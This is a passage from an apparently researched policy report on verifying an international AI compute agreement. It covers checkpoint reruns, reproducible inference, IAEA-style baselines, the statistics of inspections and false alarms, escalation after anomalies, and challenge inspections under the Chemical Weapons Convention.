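During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. Inspectors could take two consecutive checkpoints, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the later one. For inference, they could give the declared model the same prompts and compare its answers with the original ones.

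Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site saves a checkpoint every hour during a 30-day run, dividing the run into 720 segments. As with missing chips, a random sample of 60 would probably be enough to reveal cheating if 5 per cent of the segments were false. But each segment takes 10,000 chip-hours, so rerunning 60 would take about 250 days on a trusted cluster of 100 equally efficient chips, or 25 days on 1,000. With a checkpoint every minute, the 100 chips could check 60 segments in about four days, but the operator would have to store 43,200 copies of the model's state. The parties would need to decide how much storage and how many trusted chips to pay for.

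The tests need a location that both sides accept, because the operator would not want its model to leave the building and the inspectors would not trust the operator's machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party supply and operate the chips in an inner room, while the inspected party controls the space around it. The inspected party could block radio signals, limit what passes through the cables and search people on their way out. No such jointly secured cluster exists yet for checking an AI agreement.

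The operator must also be unable to change the records after it learns which jobs the inspectors have chosen. Harack describes using cryptographic commitments for this. When a job runs, the operator gives the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of the job's data, which does not reveal the contents. If the operator later produces different data, the fingerprint won't match.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a large model's inputs and outputs costs around 0.01 per cent as much as processing them. But the data may include medical records or state secrets, so they suggest deleting most of it after a few days. With quarterly visits, most records would then be deleted before inspectors could check them. Inspectors could instead choose fingerprints at random every day, and the operator could keep only the matching records until the next visit.

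**Work that does not repeat exactly.** Even an honest operator may get a slightly different result when it runs the same job twice. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips do vast numbers of additions, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which may then change the rest.

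For inference, the practical effect is often small. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which repeating a run with fixed settings reproduced more than 98 per cent of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces). Inspectors could allow for a few differences, but a dishonest operator could then blame rounding for deliberate changes.

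Several research teams have tried to remove or control the differences:

- *DiFR* (2025) accepts that runs vary. Its method replays the work with the same random choices and checks whether the remaining differences are small enough to be innocent. The team did not test speculative decoding, a common technique for producing text faster.
- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual way, then repeats the calculation in a fixed order and releases the text only if the two agree. The repeated calculation takes extra work.
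- *Vosti* (2026) fixes the order of operations for a given model and set of machines. Its developers used computer-checked proofs to show that the results stay identical however the server groups its requests.
- *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of a model's output on four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100, without changes to the core calculations. The person checking has to know a list of details about how the original run was set up.

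The last result is the most useful for an agreement, because an inspecting party could check commercial systems without asking operators to slow them down. But it would need accurate records of those details for every job it might select. Together, these studies suggest that variation in inference is becoming manageable.

Methods for checking training are less settled. Baker and colleagues say that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on equipment that gave fully repeatable results, but making results repeatable can slow down other types of chip. In some training experiments, random variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. But these experiments were limited, and an operator that knew the tests might prepare code or data to pass them. Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as testing whether the model has memorized its most recent training data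 as well as expected, but they cannot say which combination would be enough.

### How soon the methods could be ready

The main reports differ in how optimistic they sound. Baker and colleagues identify plausible solutions to every obstacle they found, but they also list much unfinished work, including suitable sensors and taps, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted clusters and accurate models of how efficiently chips can run. They would then have skilled attackers test the equipment before anyone relied on it.

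Harack and colleagues sound more hopeful, estimating that the work would take five years of serious effort. One scheme they outline needs simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified data centre for the tests. Baker and colleagues say that much the same things still have to be built. The five-year estimate depends on someone funding the work. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of their research problems were receiving little or no attention. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure monitoring hardware and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for related work.

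The experiments published since then have made progress on power readings and repeatable inference, but less on the parts that depend on cooperation between governments, such as a trusted cluster or a sensor that both American and Chinese engineers have approved. A country could develop a better algorithm alone, but its rival would also have to trust the equipment.

Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the technical methods to need years of research, but they think one type of secure monitoring processor, attached to existing chips, could be designed and tested in less than two years. Until such devices are ready, they would rely on physical access. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter March 2026 account of their work, says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

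Starting with physical access is sensible, but it can replace some instruments much better than others. Inspectors and cameras can do most of what a tracking device in a chip would do. To check what the chips are computing, inspectors would also need access to the operator's code and records, which governments and companies will be more reluctant to give. Under an agreement signed in the next year or two, inspectors could probably check the location of declared chips fairly well, but their evidence about how the chips were used would come mainly from logs, interviews and instruments that no determined opponent had yet tested.

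## How ordinary results add up to a baseline

The visits and instruments described so far would produce thousands of results a year, nearly all of them unremarkable. Somebody would then have to combine them into a judgement about a whole country, as the IAEA has long done for nuclear material. In 2025 its staff checked more than 24,000 seals, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). An intact seal shows only that nobody has opened that container, so the judgement depends on how the agency combines the results.

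### The IAEA's yearly evaluation

Roughly once a year, the agency evaluates each country's nuclear programme as a whole. Krawec describes three streams of information: reports from the state itself, results the agency collects on the ground, and everything else, such as news reports, scientific papers and information governments pass on about each other. Analysts compare the streams. If a country reported no uranium imports but a supplier reported a shipment to it, they would have reason to ask about the discrepancy even if every seal in the country was intact.

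Each analyst covers a portfolio of countries. According to the IAEA (2024), the agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat, draws the conclusions using uniform internal procedures. The Director General then reports to the Board of Governors, where member states can comment.

Outsiders can follow only part of this process, because the agency publishes a short statement each year but does not intend the fuller report for the public. Arms Control Law's blog post *The 2013 IAEA Director General’s Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014) complained that the agency had never explained how it authenticates intelligence from governments. Member states also had questions, and the Director General answered some of them in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). An AI inspectorate would probably hear the complaint about intelligence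 more often, because many tips about hidden data centres would come from the accused state's rivals.

The evaluation looks for signs of three kinds of breach, which the IAEA sets out in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). Each has a rough equivalent for AI compute.

| Breach of a nuclear agreement | Equivalent under an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Diverting declared nuclear material | Removing registered chips |
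| Undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Undeclared training at a declared data centre |
| Undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country | A hidden cluster |

The comparison is weakest in the middle row. Processing nuclear material tends to leave physical traces that inspectors can sample, while a finished training run may leave evidence only in records and on drives that the operator controls.

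### Declared material and all material

The IAEA's strongest finding about a state, known as the broader conclusion, is that all its nuclear material, including any it did not declare, remained in peaceful activities. The agency considers drawing this conclusion only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For many other states, it concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

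The figures for 2025 come from an Arabic-language news report, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) confirms the first two.

| Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material did; the agency is still evaluating whether undeclared material exists | 63 |
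| Declared material did; the state has no additional protocol | 32 |
| No conclusion, because the state has an outdated protocol for small quantities | 11 |

These rows cover 181 of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards. The other nine appear to be Iran, three states with agreements for particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan), and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. For the nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA draws a conclusion only about material in "selected facilities". It therefore has no experience of drawing a conclusion about all the nuclear material in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement.

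*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, recounts that IAEA inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Every clean result from its declared sites could have been correct, and together they would still have given a false picture of the country's nuclear activity. Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger systems that followed, although undiscovered failures would not appear in that record.

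Better access does not quickly lead to the broader conclusion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2014* (2015) reports that 65 of the 118 states with both agreements (55 per cent) had the conclusion for that year. The share for 2025 was 54 per cent. States can also lose the conclusion, as one did for 2019, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because inspectors could not verify some of its material, although the agency found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern.

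The agency can also decline to draw a conclusion. It does this for states with the outdated protocol because their terms give it too little information. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place (IAEA, 2026). An AI inspectorate would need the same option. If it could report only "compliant" or "in breach", it would be under pressure to report "compliant" for every site it could not check.

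### Which nuclear tools fit AI

Krawec matches 24 of the agency's tools to possible AI equivalents and discusses three of them in detail. She rates each for feasibility, considering the technology, the institutions it needs, the politics and how soon it could start.

The IAEA keeps a database of public information. Its system searches the internet for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, and adds new material twice a day. Software tags and ranks each item, and analysts then confirm or discard it by hand, which takes them five minutes to an hour a day. Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible because researchers could build one without permission. It would be a cheap way to learn how often companies open data centres or release models, and to check whether a company's announced expansion also appears in its country's register. It would help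 much less with secret work, because companies and governments choose what to announce.

**Voluntary reporting.** Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, or report monthly or quarterly instead of yearly. Krawec gives the AI version a medium rating and suggests that developers could publish summaries of their compute use and reports of incidents. Monthly reports would help establish a baseline because they provide twelve readings a year instead of one. But a company can stop its voluntary reports without breaking any rule, so a gap would be hard to interpret.

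Krawec gives a compulsory inventory of a data centre's hardware a low feasibility rating because no international body has the power to demand one. An agreement would create that body, and the inventory would then be one of the easier tools to use, although it would not show what the chips computed.

She recommends that AI verification combine open sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party checks. An agreement between governments should replace voluntary disclosures with compulsory declarations as far as possible, because a company that can choose to disclose nothing may leave inspectors without a claim to check against other evidence.

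### The three parts of a baseline

A conclusion about a country covers one year, while a baseline builds up over several. The baseline consists of a typical level, a normal range of variation around it, and a list of exceptions that inspectors have explained.

The next table shows an invented year at a site with 20,000 H100s.

| Month | Average power (MW) | Failed chips | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
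| January | 19.6 | 64 | |
| February | 19.8 | 71 | |
| March | 19.5 | 60 | |
| April | 17.1 | 66 | Half the site shut for eight days of maintenance |
| May | 19.9 | 69 | |
| June | 20.4 | 74 | |
| July | 20.9 | 112 | A cooling pump failed |
| August | 20.8 | 73 | |
| September | 20.3 | 65 | |
| October | 17.3 | 62 | The other half shut for eight days |
| November | 19.7 | 70 | |
| December | 18.6 | 58 | |

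Excluding the two months with shutdowns, the typical power level is about 20 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip including cooling. A common way to set the normal range is to take two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings spread) either side of the average, which should include about 95 per cent of ordinary months. This gives a range of 18.6 to 21.3 megawatts. Excluding July, there are typically about 67 failures a month.

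The list of exceptions keeps the normal range narrow. If inspectors included April and October, the range would widen to between 17.0 and 22.0 megawatts. If somebody later removed 2,000 chips, cutting the average to about 18 megawatts, that reading would fall outside the narrow range but inside the wide one.

An exception should go on the list only after inspectors have checked the explanation. For July, they would want the repair record for the pump, and would expect to find the extra failures in the hall it cooled. If 41 of the failed chips came from that hall, the other 71 would be an ordinary month's total. Without such checks, an operator could explain away an unusual total by reporting a broken pump.

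One year of readings is too short for some purposes. If chips fail independently, the monthly total should vary between about 50 and 83, so a later month with 80 failures would be ordinary even though well above most of the first year's figures. The low power reading in December might reflect a holiday lull that returns every year or might have a different cause, and inspectors would need readings from several Decembers to find out.

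Even a good baseline for power can miss a serious breach. The normal range extends about 7 per cent either side of the average. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 7 per cent of this site's monthly processing is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. An operator that planned to cheat in the third year could also widen the range on purpose by making its power use as erratic as possible in the first two.

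A country's baseline would combine the records of all its sites with records on its authorities and operators, including how long they take to answer questions, how often they postpone visits and how many wrong serial numbers inspectors find in each sample.

### What a run of clean results proves

Suppose that inspectors choose 60 site-months at random, each being one site's record for one month, and find no breach in any of them. If 5 per cent of all site-months contained a breach, the chance of 60 clean results would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. Inspectors can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of breaches is below 5 per cent. For n clean checks, the upper bound is:

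p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is an upper limit on the rate of cheating, not an estimate of it. The true rate may well be zero, but 60 checks are too few to show it. About 300 clean checks would lower the bound to 1 per cent, and 3,000 to 0.1 per cent.

A low breach rate can still matter. A country with 60 declared facilities has 720 site-months a year, so a rate of 5 per cent would mean breaches in about 35 of them. In one of those months, the site with 20,000 H100s could complete about twenty training runs at the MIRI ceiling. If only one site-month had a breach, inspectors would have to check 684 of the 720 to be 95 per cent sure of finding it.

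The calculation also assumes that each check would have caught a breach if there had been one. If checks catch only half of breaches, the bound from 60 clean results doubles to about 10 per cent, and inspectors need about 120 checks to get back to 5 per cent. But extra checks help only if each has an independent chance of catching a breach. An operator that had found a reliable way to fake its logs would pass every check that relied on them. Inspectors would therefore do better to vary their methods, using power readings in some checks and reruns or interviews in others, than to repeat one method.

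### When the inspected party is trying to cheat

The simple statistic works well for chips that fail at random, because their failures do not depend on when inspectors visit. A government has at least some idea of when inspectors are coming and can time its violations to avoid them. If visits always took place in March and September, it could break the rules in the other ten months and never fail a check. After 60 clean visits, the formula would still give an upper bound of 5 per cent on the violation rate, although the government could be breaking the rules 83 per cent of the time.

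Random selection takes away much of this advantage. If inspectors check 60 of the 720 site-months, each has a one-in-twelve chance of selection, and a cheating government cannot lower that chance by choosing its month carefully. Assuming the checks work, a government that cheated in one site-month would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting caught. If it cheated in twelve, the chance would be about 65 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at catching persistent cheating than at catching a single breach, and a government may want only one banned training run.

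Inspectors can make their choice harder to foresee by selecting months that have already ended. The operator would have to keep every month's records good enough to pass inspection, and the digital fingerprints described earlier would prevent it from rewriting them after the draw. This works for stored readings and logs, but inspectors still need a surprise visit to see the building as it is that day.

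The selection rules can weaken the method too. If the agreement allows 18 visits a year and inspectors have used them all by the end of October, operators know that nobody will come in November or December. Inspectors should hold some visits back, and a site they have just visited should stay in the draw. Both governments also need to believe that the draw is random. Each could commit to a secret number in advance, and the two numbers combined could determine the selection, so neither government could control the result.

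An inspected party may also influence the results by refusing a check. Suppose inspectors select 60 site-months, find 57 of them clean and cannot examine the other three. Reporting 57 clean checks and an upper bound of about 5 per cent would be misleading, because a guilty party would refuse the checks it expected to fail. If all three refusals concealed breaches, the upper bound would be about 12 per cent. Inspectors could publish both figures and let each government decide how suspicious the refusals were.

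### Whether a baseline can keep up with AI

A baseline is useful only while the past resembles the present. In the nuclear industry it usually does. The IAEA applied safeguards at over 1,300 sites in 2024 and over 1,400 in 2025, and a reactor can run for decades. AI changes much faster, in cycles of six to 24 months by the Uppsala estimate. American officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies in about six months. If the site in the example doubled its number of chips over a year at a steady pace, its power use would leave the normal range in about five weeks.

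The simplest answer is to track ratios instead of levels. If the site grew from 20,000 to 30,000 H100s, its power use should rise from 20 to about 30 megawatts and its failures from 67 to about 100 a month. But power per chip and failures per chip would stay roughly the same, so inspectors could keep using them. They would need separate ratios for each type of chip, since a new model may use more power or fail more often in its first months. A change in workload could also alter the ratios, so inspectors would need separate ones for sites that mainly train models and sites that mainly serve customers.

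Ratios have a drawback when the agreement sets an absolute limit, because the same unexplained share could hide more forbidden work at a larger site. The problem also grows as algorithms improve. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues estimate, a gap of constant size becomes three times as useful to a cheat every year. Inspectors would therefore have to reduce the unexplained share as sites grew, even if the old share had never caused trouble.

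Another answer is to revise the baseline often, for example each quarter, using the previous twelve months of data. This keeps it current but allows slow cheating. An operator could raise its unexplained processing by half a percentage point each quarter, from 2 per cent to 6 per cent over two years. Each reading would be close to the latest baseline, because the baseline would rise along with the cheating. Inspectors should keep older baselines and compare each reading with them too. The rise from 2 to 6 per cent would then be obvious, and the operator would have to explain it.

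Notice of planned changes is probably the most useful of these measures, because it lets inspectors compare growth with a prediction. Suppose the operator tells inspectors in March that it will add 10,000 H100s by June. They can predict that power use will settle at about 30 megawatts, normally within a range of roughly 28 to 32. If it settles at 33, the extra three megawatts would be enough to power about 3,000 unregistered chips. The MIRI draft already requires 14 days' notice before chips move, but an operator usually knows about an expansion months earlier and could give its forecast then. Over several expansions, inspectors would also learn how accurate that operator's forecasts usually are.

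Records of how people behave should stay useful for longer than records of equipment. New chips do not change how quickly a site manager answers questions, how often technicians break a seal without a work order, or how long a ministry takes to arrange a visit, so these records could remain useful through several generations of hardware unless the site changed hands. Seasonal patterns in power use are much less likely to last, because inspectors would need several years of data to recognise a holiday lull, and by then the operator might have replaced all the chips and be serving mostly different customers.

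## Deciding what an odd result means

With a good baseline, inspectors can tell that a reading is unusual, but they still have to find out why. Most unusual readings will come from honest sites, so operators would soon stop cooperating if inspectors accused them of a breach each time. But inspectors would miss the rare real breach if they dismissed every unusual reading.

### Five kinds of finding

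The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards terms (2022) has terms for several kinds of odd result. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within an operator's records, or between those records and what the state reported or the inspectors saw. An anomaly is more serious, and is either an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse or another problem that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Examples include signs of tampering with a seal, an unreported change to a plant's design and a refusal to let inspectors in. Writers on AI verification use "anomaly" more loosely, for any unexplained departure from the declaration or the baseline.

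The glossary has no legal status, and an AI agreement would need additional terms. The glossary separates transcription mistakes from measurement errors but has no entry for a clerical error. Its definition of non-compliance covers any violation of a state's obligations, from a late report to diverted plutonium. Baker and colleagues distinguish a substantive violation, which breaks the main rule, from a procedural one, such as refusing to cooperate with a check. They also use "ambiguous finding" for evidence that does not settle whether a party complied, such as a suggestive remark in an interview.

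| Finding | Example at a data centre |
|---|---|
| Clerical error | A clerk enters a delivery of 64 chips twice, so the register shows 64 more than the building holds |
| Anomaly | An inspector finds a broken rack seal and no work order to explain it |
| Ambiguous finding | A technician remembers a weekend training job, the manager says it was a hardware test, and the logs fit both accounts |
| Procedural breach | The operator moves 200 chips to another declared site after 9 days' notice instead of 14 |
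| Substantive breach | The operator completes a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^24 |

A case can move from one row to another as inspectors learn more. The 64 missing chips are an anomaly until somebody finds the duplicate entry. If nobody finds it, inspectors may have to conclude that the chips are gone, just as the IAEA may conclude that nuclear material is missing when a discrepancy has no satisfactory explanation. The agency also warns that a broken seal does not necessarily mean anyone removed anything, and it measures the material again to find out. At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips in the rack, but the count would not show whether somebody had tampered with a sensor while the rack was open.

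Very small mismatches may not be worth querying. The IAEA leaves unmatched shipments out of its quarterly queries to states if they are below about 0.002 of a significant quantity. If an AI agreement set the significant quantity at 1,000 chips, the same fraction would be two chips. Inspectors should still record these small mismatches, because a site with unusually many of them may have a problem.

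A procedural breach is harder to judge, because it may be carelessness or a way of hiding something worse. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That is reasonable when an operator keeps inspectors out of a server hall, but it would be excessive when notice of a transfer was given five days late and the records at both sites match.

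The MIRI draft contains a much stronger presumption. Under its definitions, any AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. But an operator could exceed a limit by miscounting. Scher and colleagues count FLOP as 16-bit equivalents or as total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. An engineer who converted an 8-bit run into 16-bit equivalents might report 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the correct 1.2 × 10^24.

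### How many alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors check 200 sites every month, and 1 per cent of the checks on compliant activity raise an alarm. The IAEA gives 1 per cent as an example of the very small false-alarm probability it would normally choose. The 2,400 checks in a year would produce about 24 false alarms. Suppose also that one of the checks covers a real breach and has an 80 per cent chance of catching it. The expected number of real alarms is then 0.8, and their share of all alarms is:

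0.8 / (24 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

Only about one alarm in 31 would be real. An alarm is still useful, because the chance that a particular check covered the breach was only one in 2,400 beforehand. But a minister told that the test had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate might easily think the site was 99 per cent certain to be guilty.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common cheating is, which inspectors do not know. With no breaches, every alarm would be false, but if 24 of the year's checks covered breaches, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

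Inspectors could reduce false alarms by reacting only to larger departures from the baseline. The table shows the effect, assuming that ordinary readings follow a bell curve and that a breach shifts the curve by a fixed amount, chosen to match the 80 per cent figure above.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Chance of missing the breach | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 6% | 0.8% |
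| 1% | 24 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 47% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.24 | 71% | 55% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would spare about 22 honest operators a year from suspicion, but inspectors would then miss the breach nearly half the time. The threshold should depend on which mistake does more harm. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once, so on their view many false alarms would be worth tolerating. For a rule that only requires states to report chip numbers, missing a breach one month matters less, because inspectors can catch it the next.

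In the previous section, the normal range for a site's power use was two standard deviations either side of the average. Applied to 200 sites, that range would flag about 109 ordinary site-months a year. The IAEA uses two or three standard deviations in its tests for missing material, depending on the false-alarm probability it wants. Using three for power use would reduce the 109 to six or seven.

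A breach that lasts several months is easier to tell from chance. If false alarms were independent, two in a row at the same compliant site would happen only about once every four years across all 200 sites. But a faulty meter could cause a false alarm every month, so inspectors should test the meter before drawing any conclusion from repeated alarms.

The IAEA's glossary advises examining the circumstances of an outlier before discarding it, because discarding it without an explanation can make the remaining data look less variable than they should. If inspectors deleted unexplained readings from the baseline after dealing with alarms, the normal range could become too narrow, and honest sites would then raise even more alarms.

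### Following one anomaly up the ladder

Baker and colleagues set out five responses to an ambiguous finding, from mildest to most severe. Each has drawbacks for both sides.

| Response | Cost to the inspecting party | Cost to the inspected party |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Shows what it noticed and gives a cheat time to prepare | Staff time |
| Focused investigation | Takes inspectors and analysts away from other sites | Disruption to staff and customers |
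| More intrusive methods | May face the same demand in return | Exposure of code or data |
| Precautionary pause | Loses credibility if the suspicion was wrong | Lost income and delayed work |
| Partial penalty or threat | Has to defend a punishment without proof | May be punished for something it did not do |

In a hypothetical case, a site with 20,000 H100s has declared only inference, but the inspectors' power meter records the repeating cycle of a training run for 40 hours over a weekend. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could have performed about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, just above the MIRI draft's ceiling.

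The inspectors first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a consultative commission, a standing body where the parties discuss compliance. The operator answers that, after a software update, engineers were testing the chips by making them all repeat the same calculation.

Most cases should end with the operator's answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of innocent operators can explain the result convincingly, and so can 30 per cent of guilty ones. Of the 24 false alarms in a year, about 2.4 would remain, along with 0.56 of the 0.8 real ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 3 per cent to 19 per cent with little effort, but some guilty operators would escape further scrutiny.

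The operator's test log covers only 26 of the 40 hours, so the inspectors begin a focused investigation. They interview the engineers who were on duty, rerun more of that weekend's jobs than usual, and look for the same pattern at the operator's other sites. Baker and colleagues point out that the burden of such an investigation gives operators a reason to keep their records in order. They compare it with the IAEA's practice of taking a complete new inventory of a nuclear facility. A complete recount of the chips here would take three pairs of inspectors about 26 working days, at 15 minutes for each of the 2,500 servers. It would be little use, since nobody suspects chips are missing.

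The operator now says that during the other 14 hours a customer was running a confidential job on 3,000 of the chips. On 3,000 chips, the job would have used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and on all 20,000 about 4 × 10^23. If it was post-training, the smaller amount would be within the draft's limit of 10^23 but would still have needed approval, and the larger would be four times the limit.

To find out what the job was, the inspectors ask for more intrusive methods. An automated compliance test would normally give them only a yes or a no, but with the operator's consent it could also report what kind of work the job did. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm or a small amount of data. People could also read the code, starting with the operator's engineers who already know it. The inspectors would read it themselves only as a last resort, because doing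 so would give up the confidentiality the system was designed to protect. Here, the longer test output shows that the job modified an existing language model. The operator has therefore committed at least a procedural breach, but the number of chips is still in dispute.

The inspectors could demand a precautionary pause, which Baker and colleagues reserve for extreme cases. They would then know that no further violation was under way on the declared chips while they investigated. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price the paper uses in another calculation, pausing the whole site would cost about $960,000 a day, and pausing only the 3,000 chips would cost $144,000. Neither would undo a run that had finished weeks earlier, so asking the operator to take the modified model out of service would probably be more useful here.

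If the records never establish how many chips took part, the governments enforcing the agreement could impose or threaten part of the penalty for a substantive breach. Baker and colleagues include this option because a party could otherwise build up a significant violation from several ambiguous ones. Three 14-hour jobs on all 20,000 chips would add up to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a full forbidden training run. A partial penalty would be hard to justify any earlier, because one imposed at the first alarm would fall on an innocent operator about 97 times in 100. Baker and colleagues also mention applying a penalty with some probability, but few governments would accept a punishment decided by chance.

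All this would take weeks, and the suspected run was over in a weekend, so the ladder mainly serves to deter and punish breaches. Baker and colleagues observe that detecting a violation a few hours sooner may matter little if the questions and political deliberations that follow take days.

### Challenge inspections

The inspected party can block most of these steps by withholding consent, and none of them gives inspectors access to an undeclared site. Challenge inspections are meant for such cases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member may demand an inspection of any place under another member's control, which that member must permit. Under the article, members should first ask for an explanation, which the suspected state has ten days to provide, but they may go straight to an inspection.

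Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the point of entry. According to the convention's rules, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the team explains its mandate on arrival, and the host does not have to accept the perimeter drawn by the requesting state. The host may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the team received, so obstruction is at least recorded.

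The convention makes an inspection difficult to block. Its Executive Council has 12 hours to stop one, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. On a council of 41, that takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. To discourage abuse, the council can consider charging a state some of the costs if it misused its right to request an inspection.

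By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 routine inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, and describes them as cooperative events. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba accused the United States of a breach at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested a challenge inspection.

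Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the gap to great-power patrons. The Syrian case partly supports their explanation. According to Al-Bab (2019), a small group of countries led by Russia repeatedly tried to obstruct the OPCW's investigations there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching airstrikes on Syria in April 2018. Under the voting rule, Russia would have needed the votes of about thirty other members to block the request. A patron would instead have had to protect Syria by helping it obstruct the inspection team or by preventing any punishment afterwards.

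The patron explanation is less convincing for Iran, which Washington was willing to accuse in public. Other reasons may matter as much. A request for an inspection has to include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would claim that they had cleared it. An accuser might also face a request in return.

States could sometimes get an answer without a challenge inspection. An OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The finding came about three years after the attacks.

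Inspectors of AI compute may have less time than chemical inspectors to investigate an odd result. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips fits in 125 servers, which a crew with a few trucks could probably remove overnight. The empty room would still have its power supply and cooling, but these would not show what the chips had computed or where they had gone.

### Automatic triggers and the veto

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies should trigger challenge inspections automatically. This would remove several of the obstacles above, since no state would have to make an accusation, reveal its intelligence or risk retaliation. A host might also find it easier to admit inspectors because of a meter reading than because of a rival's accusation.

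It is difficult to choose which results should trigger a challenge inspection. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 200 sites would produce about 24 unnecessary challenge inspections a year, more than the 18 visits of all kinds that New START allowed each side. Some instruments would raise far too many false alarms to be used as triggers. For example, 10,000 of Kimpson's current sensors would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at the rate he measured.

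An agreement could require odd results from two instruments before an inspection starts. If each had the error rates in the example and their errors were independent, false triggers would fall to about one every four years, while the chance of catching the breach would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. That seems a good trade-off, but a single event such as a cooling failure might affect both instruments, so the real number of false triggers would be higher.

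A government could also exploit the trigger by setting off harmless alarms at its own sites until the inspectors were too busy to respond to a real one. If it knew the threshold, it could keep its violations just below that level. Keeping the threshold secret would prevent this, but then a state that received inspectors could not confirm that the alarm was genuine.

The MIRI draft leaves much more to governments. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. With only two members, neither could outvote the other, so each could veto any decision that needed the council's approval, including a decision to pursue a suspicion about itself or a friendly country. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects where power lies, and they expect the council to admit other members as necessary. Their draft also supports separate American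 and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so a veto would not stop either country from gathering evidence.

An automatic trigger could bypass a veto on starting an inspection, but it would not make the host admit the inspectors. If the host refused, somebody would still have to decide how to respond, and a patron could protect the host at that stage.

Automating the steps that follow an inspection would be dangerous. A false alarm could send inspectors to a military data centre, and the host could turn them away. If the agreement treats refusal as evidence of a substantive breach, and presumes that such a breach is an attempt to build superintelligence, the other parties could soon be considering what the MIRI draft calls Protective Actions, which can include disrupting the suspected project. The draft commits parties to a dispute resolution process to avoid taking such action unnecessarily.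 Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement, which would also give governments a chance to stop the escalation.

It would be safer if an odd result automatically triggered only clarification and focused investigation, and governments decided on pauses and penalties. The agreement could also adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. On a council of two, both members would have to object, so neither could block an inspection of its own sites alone.

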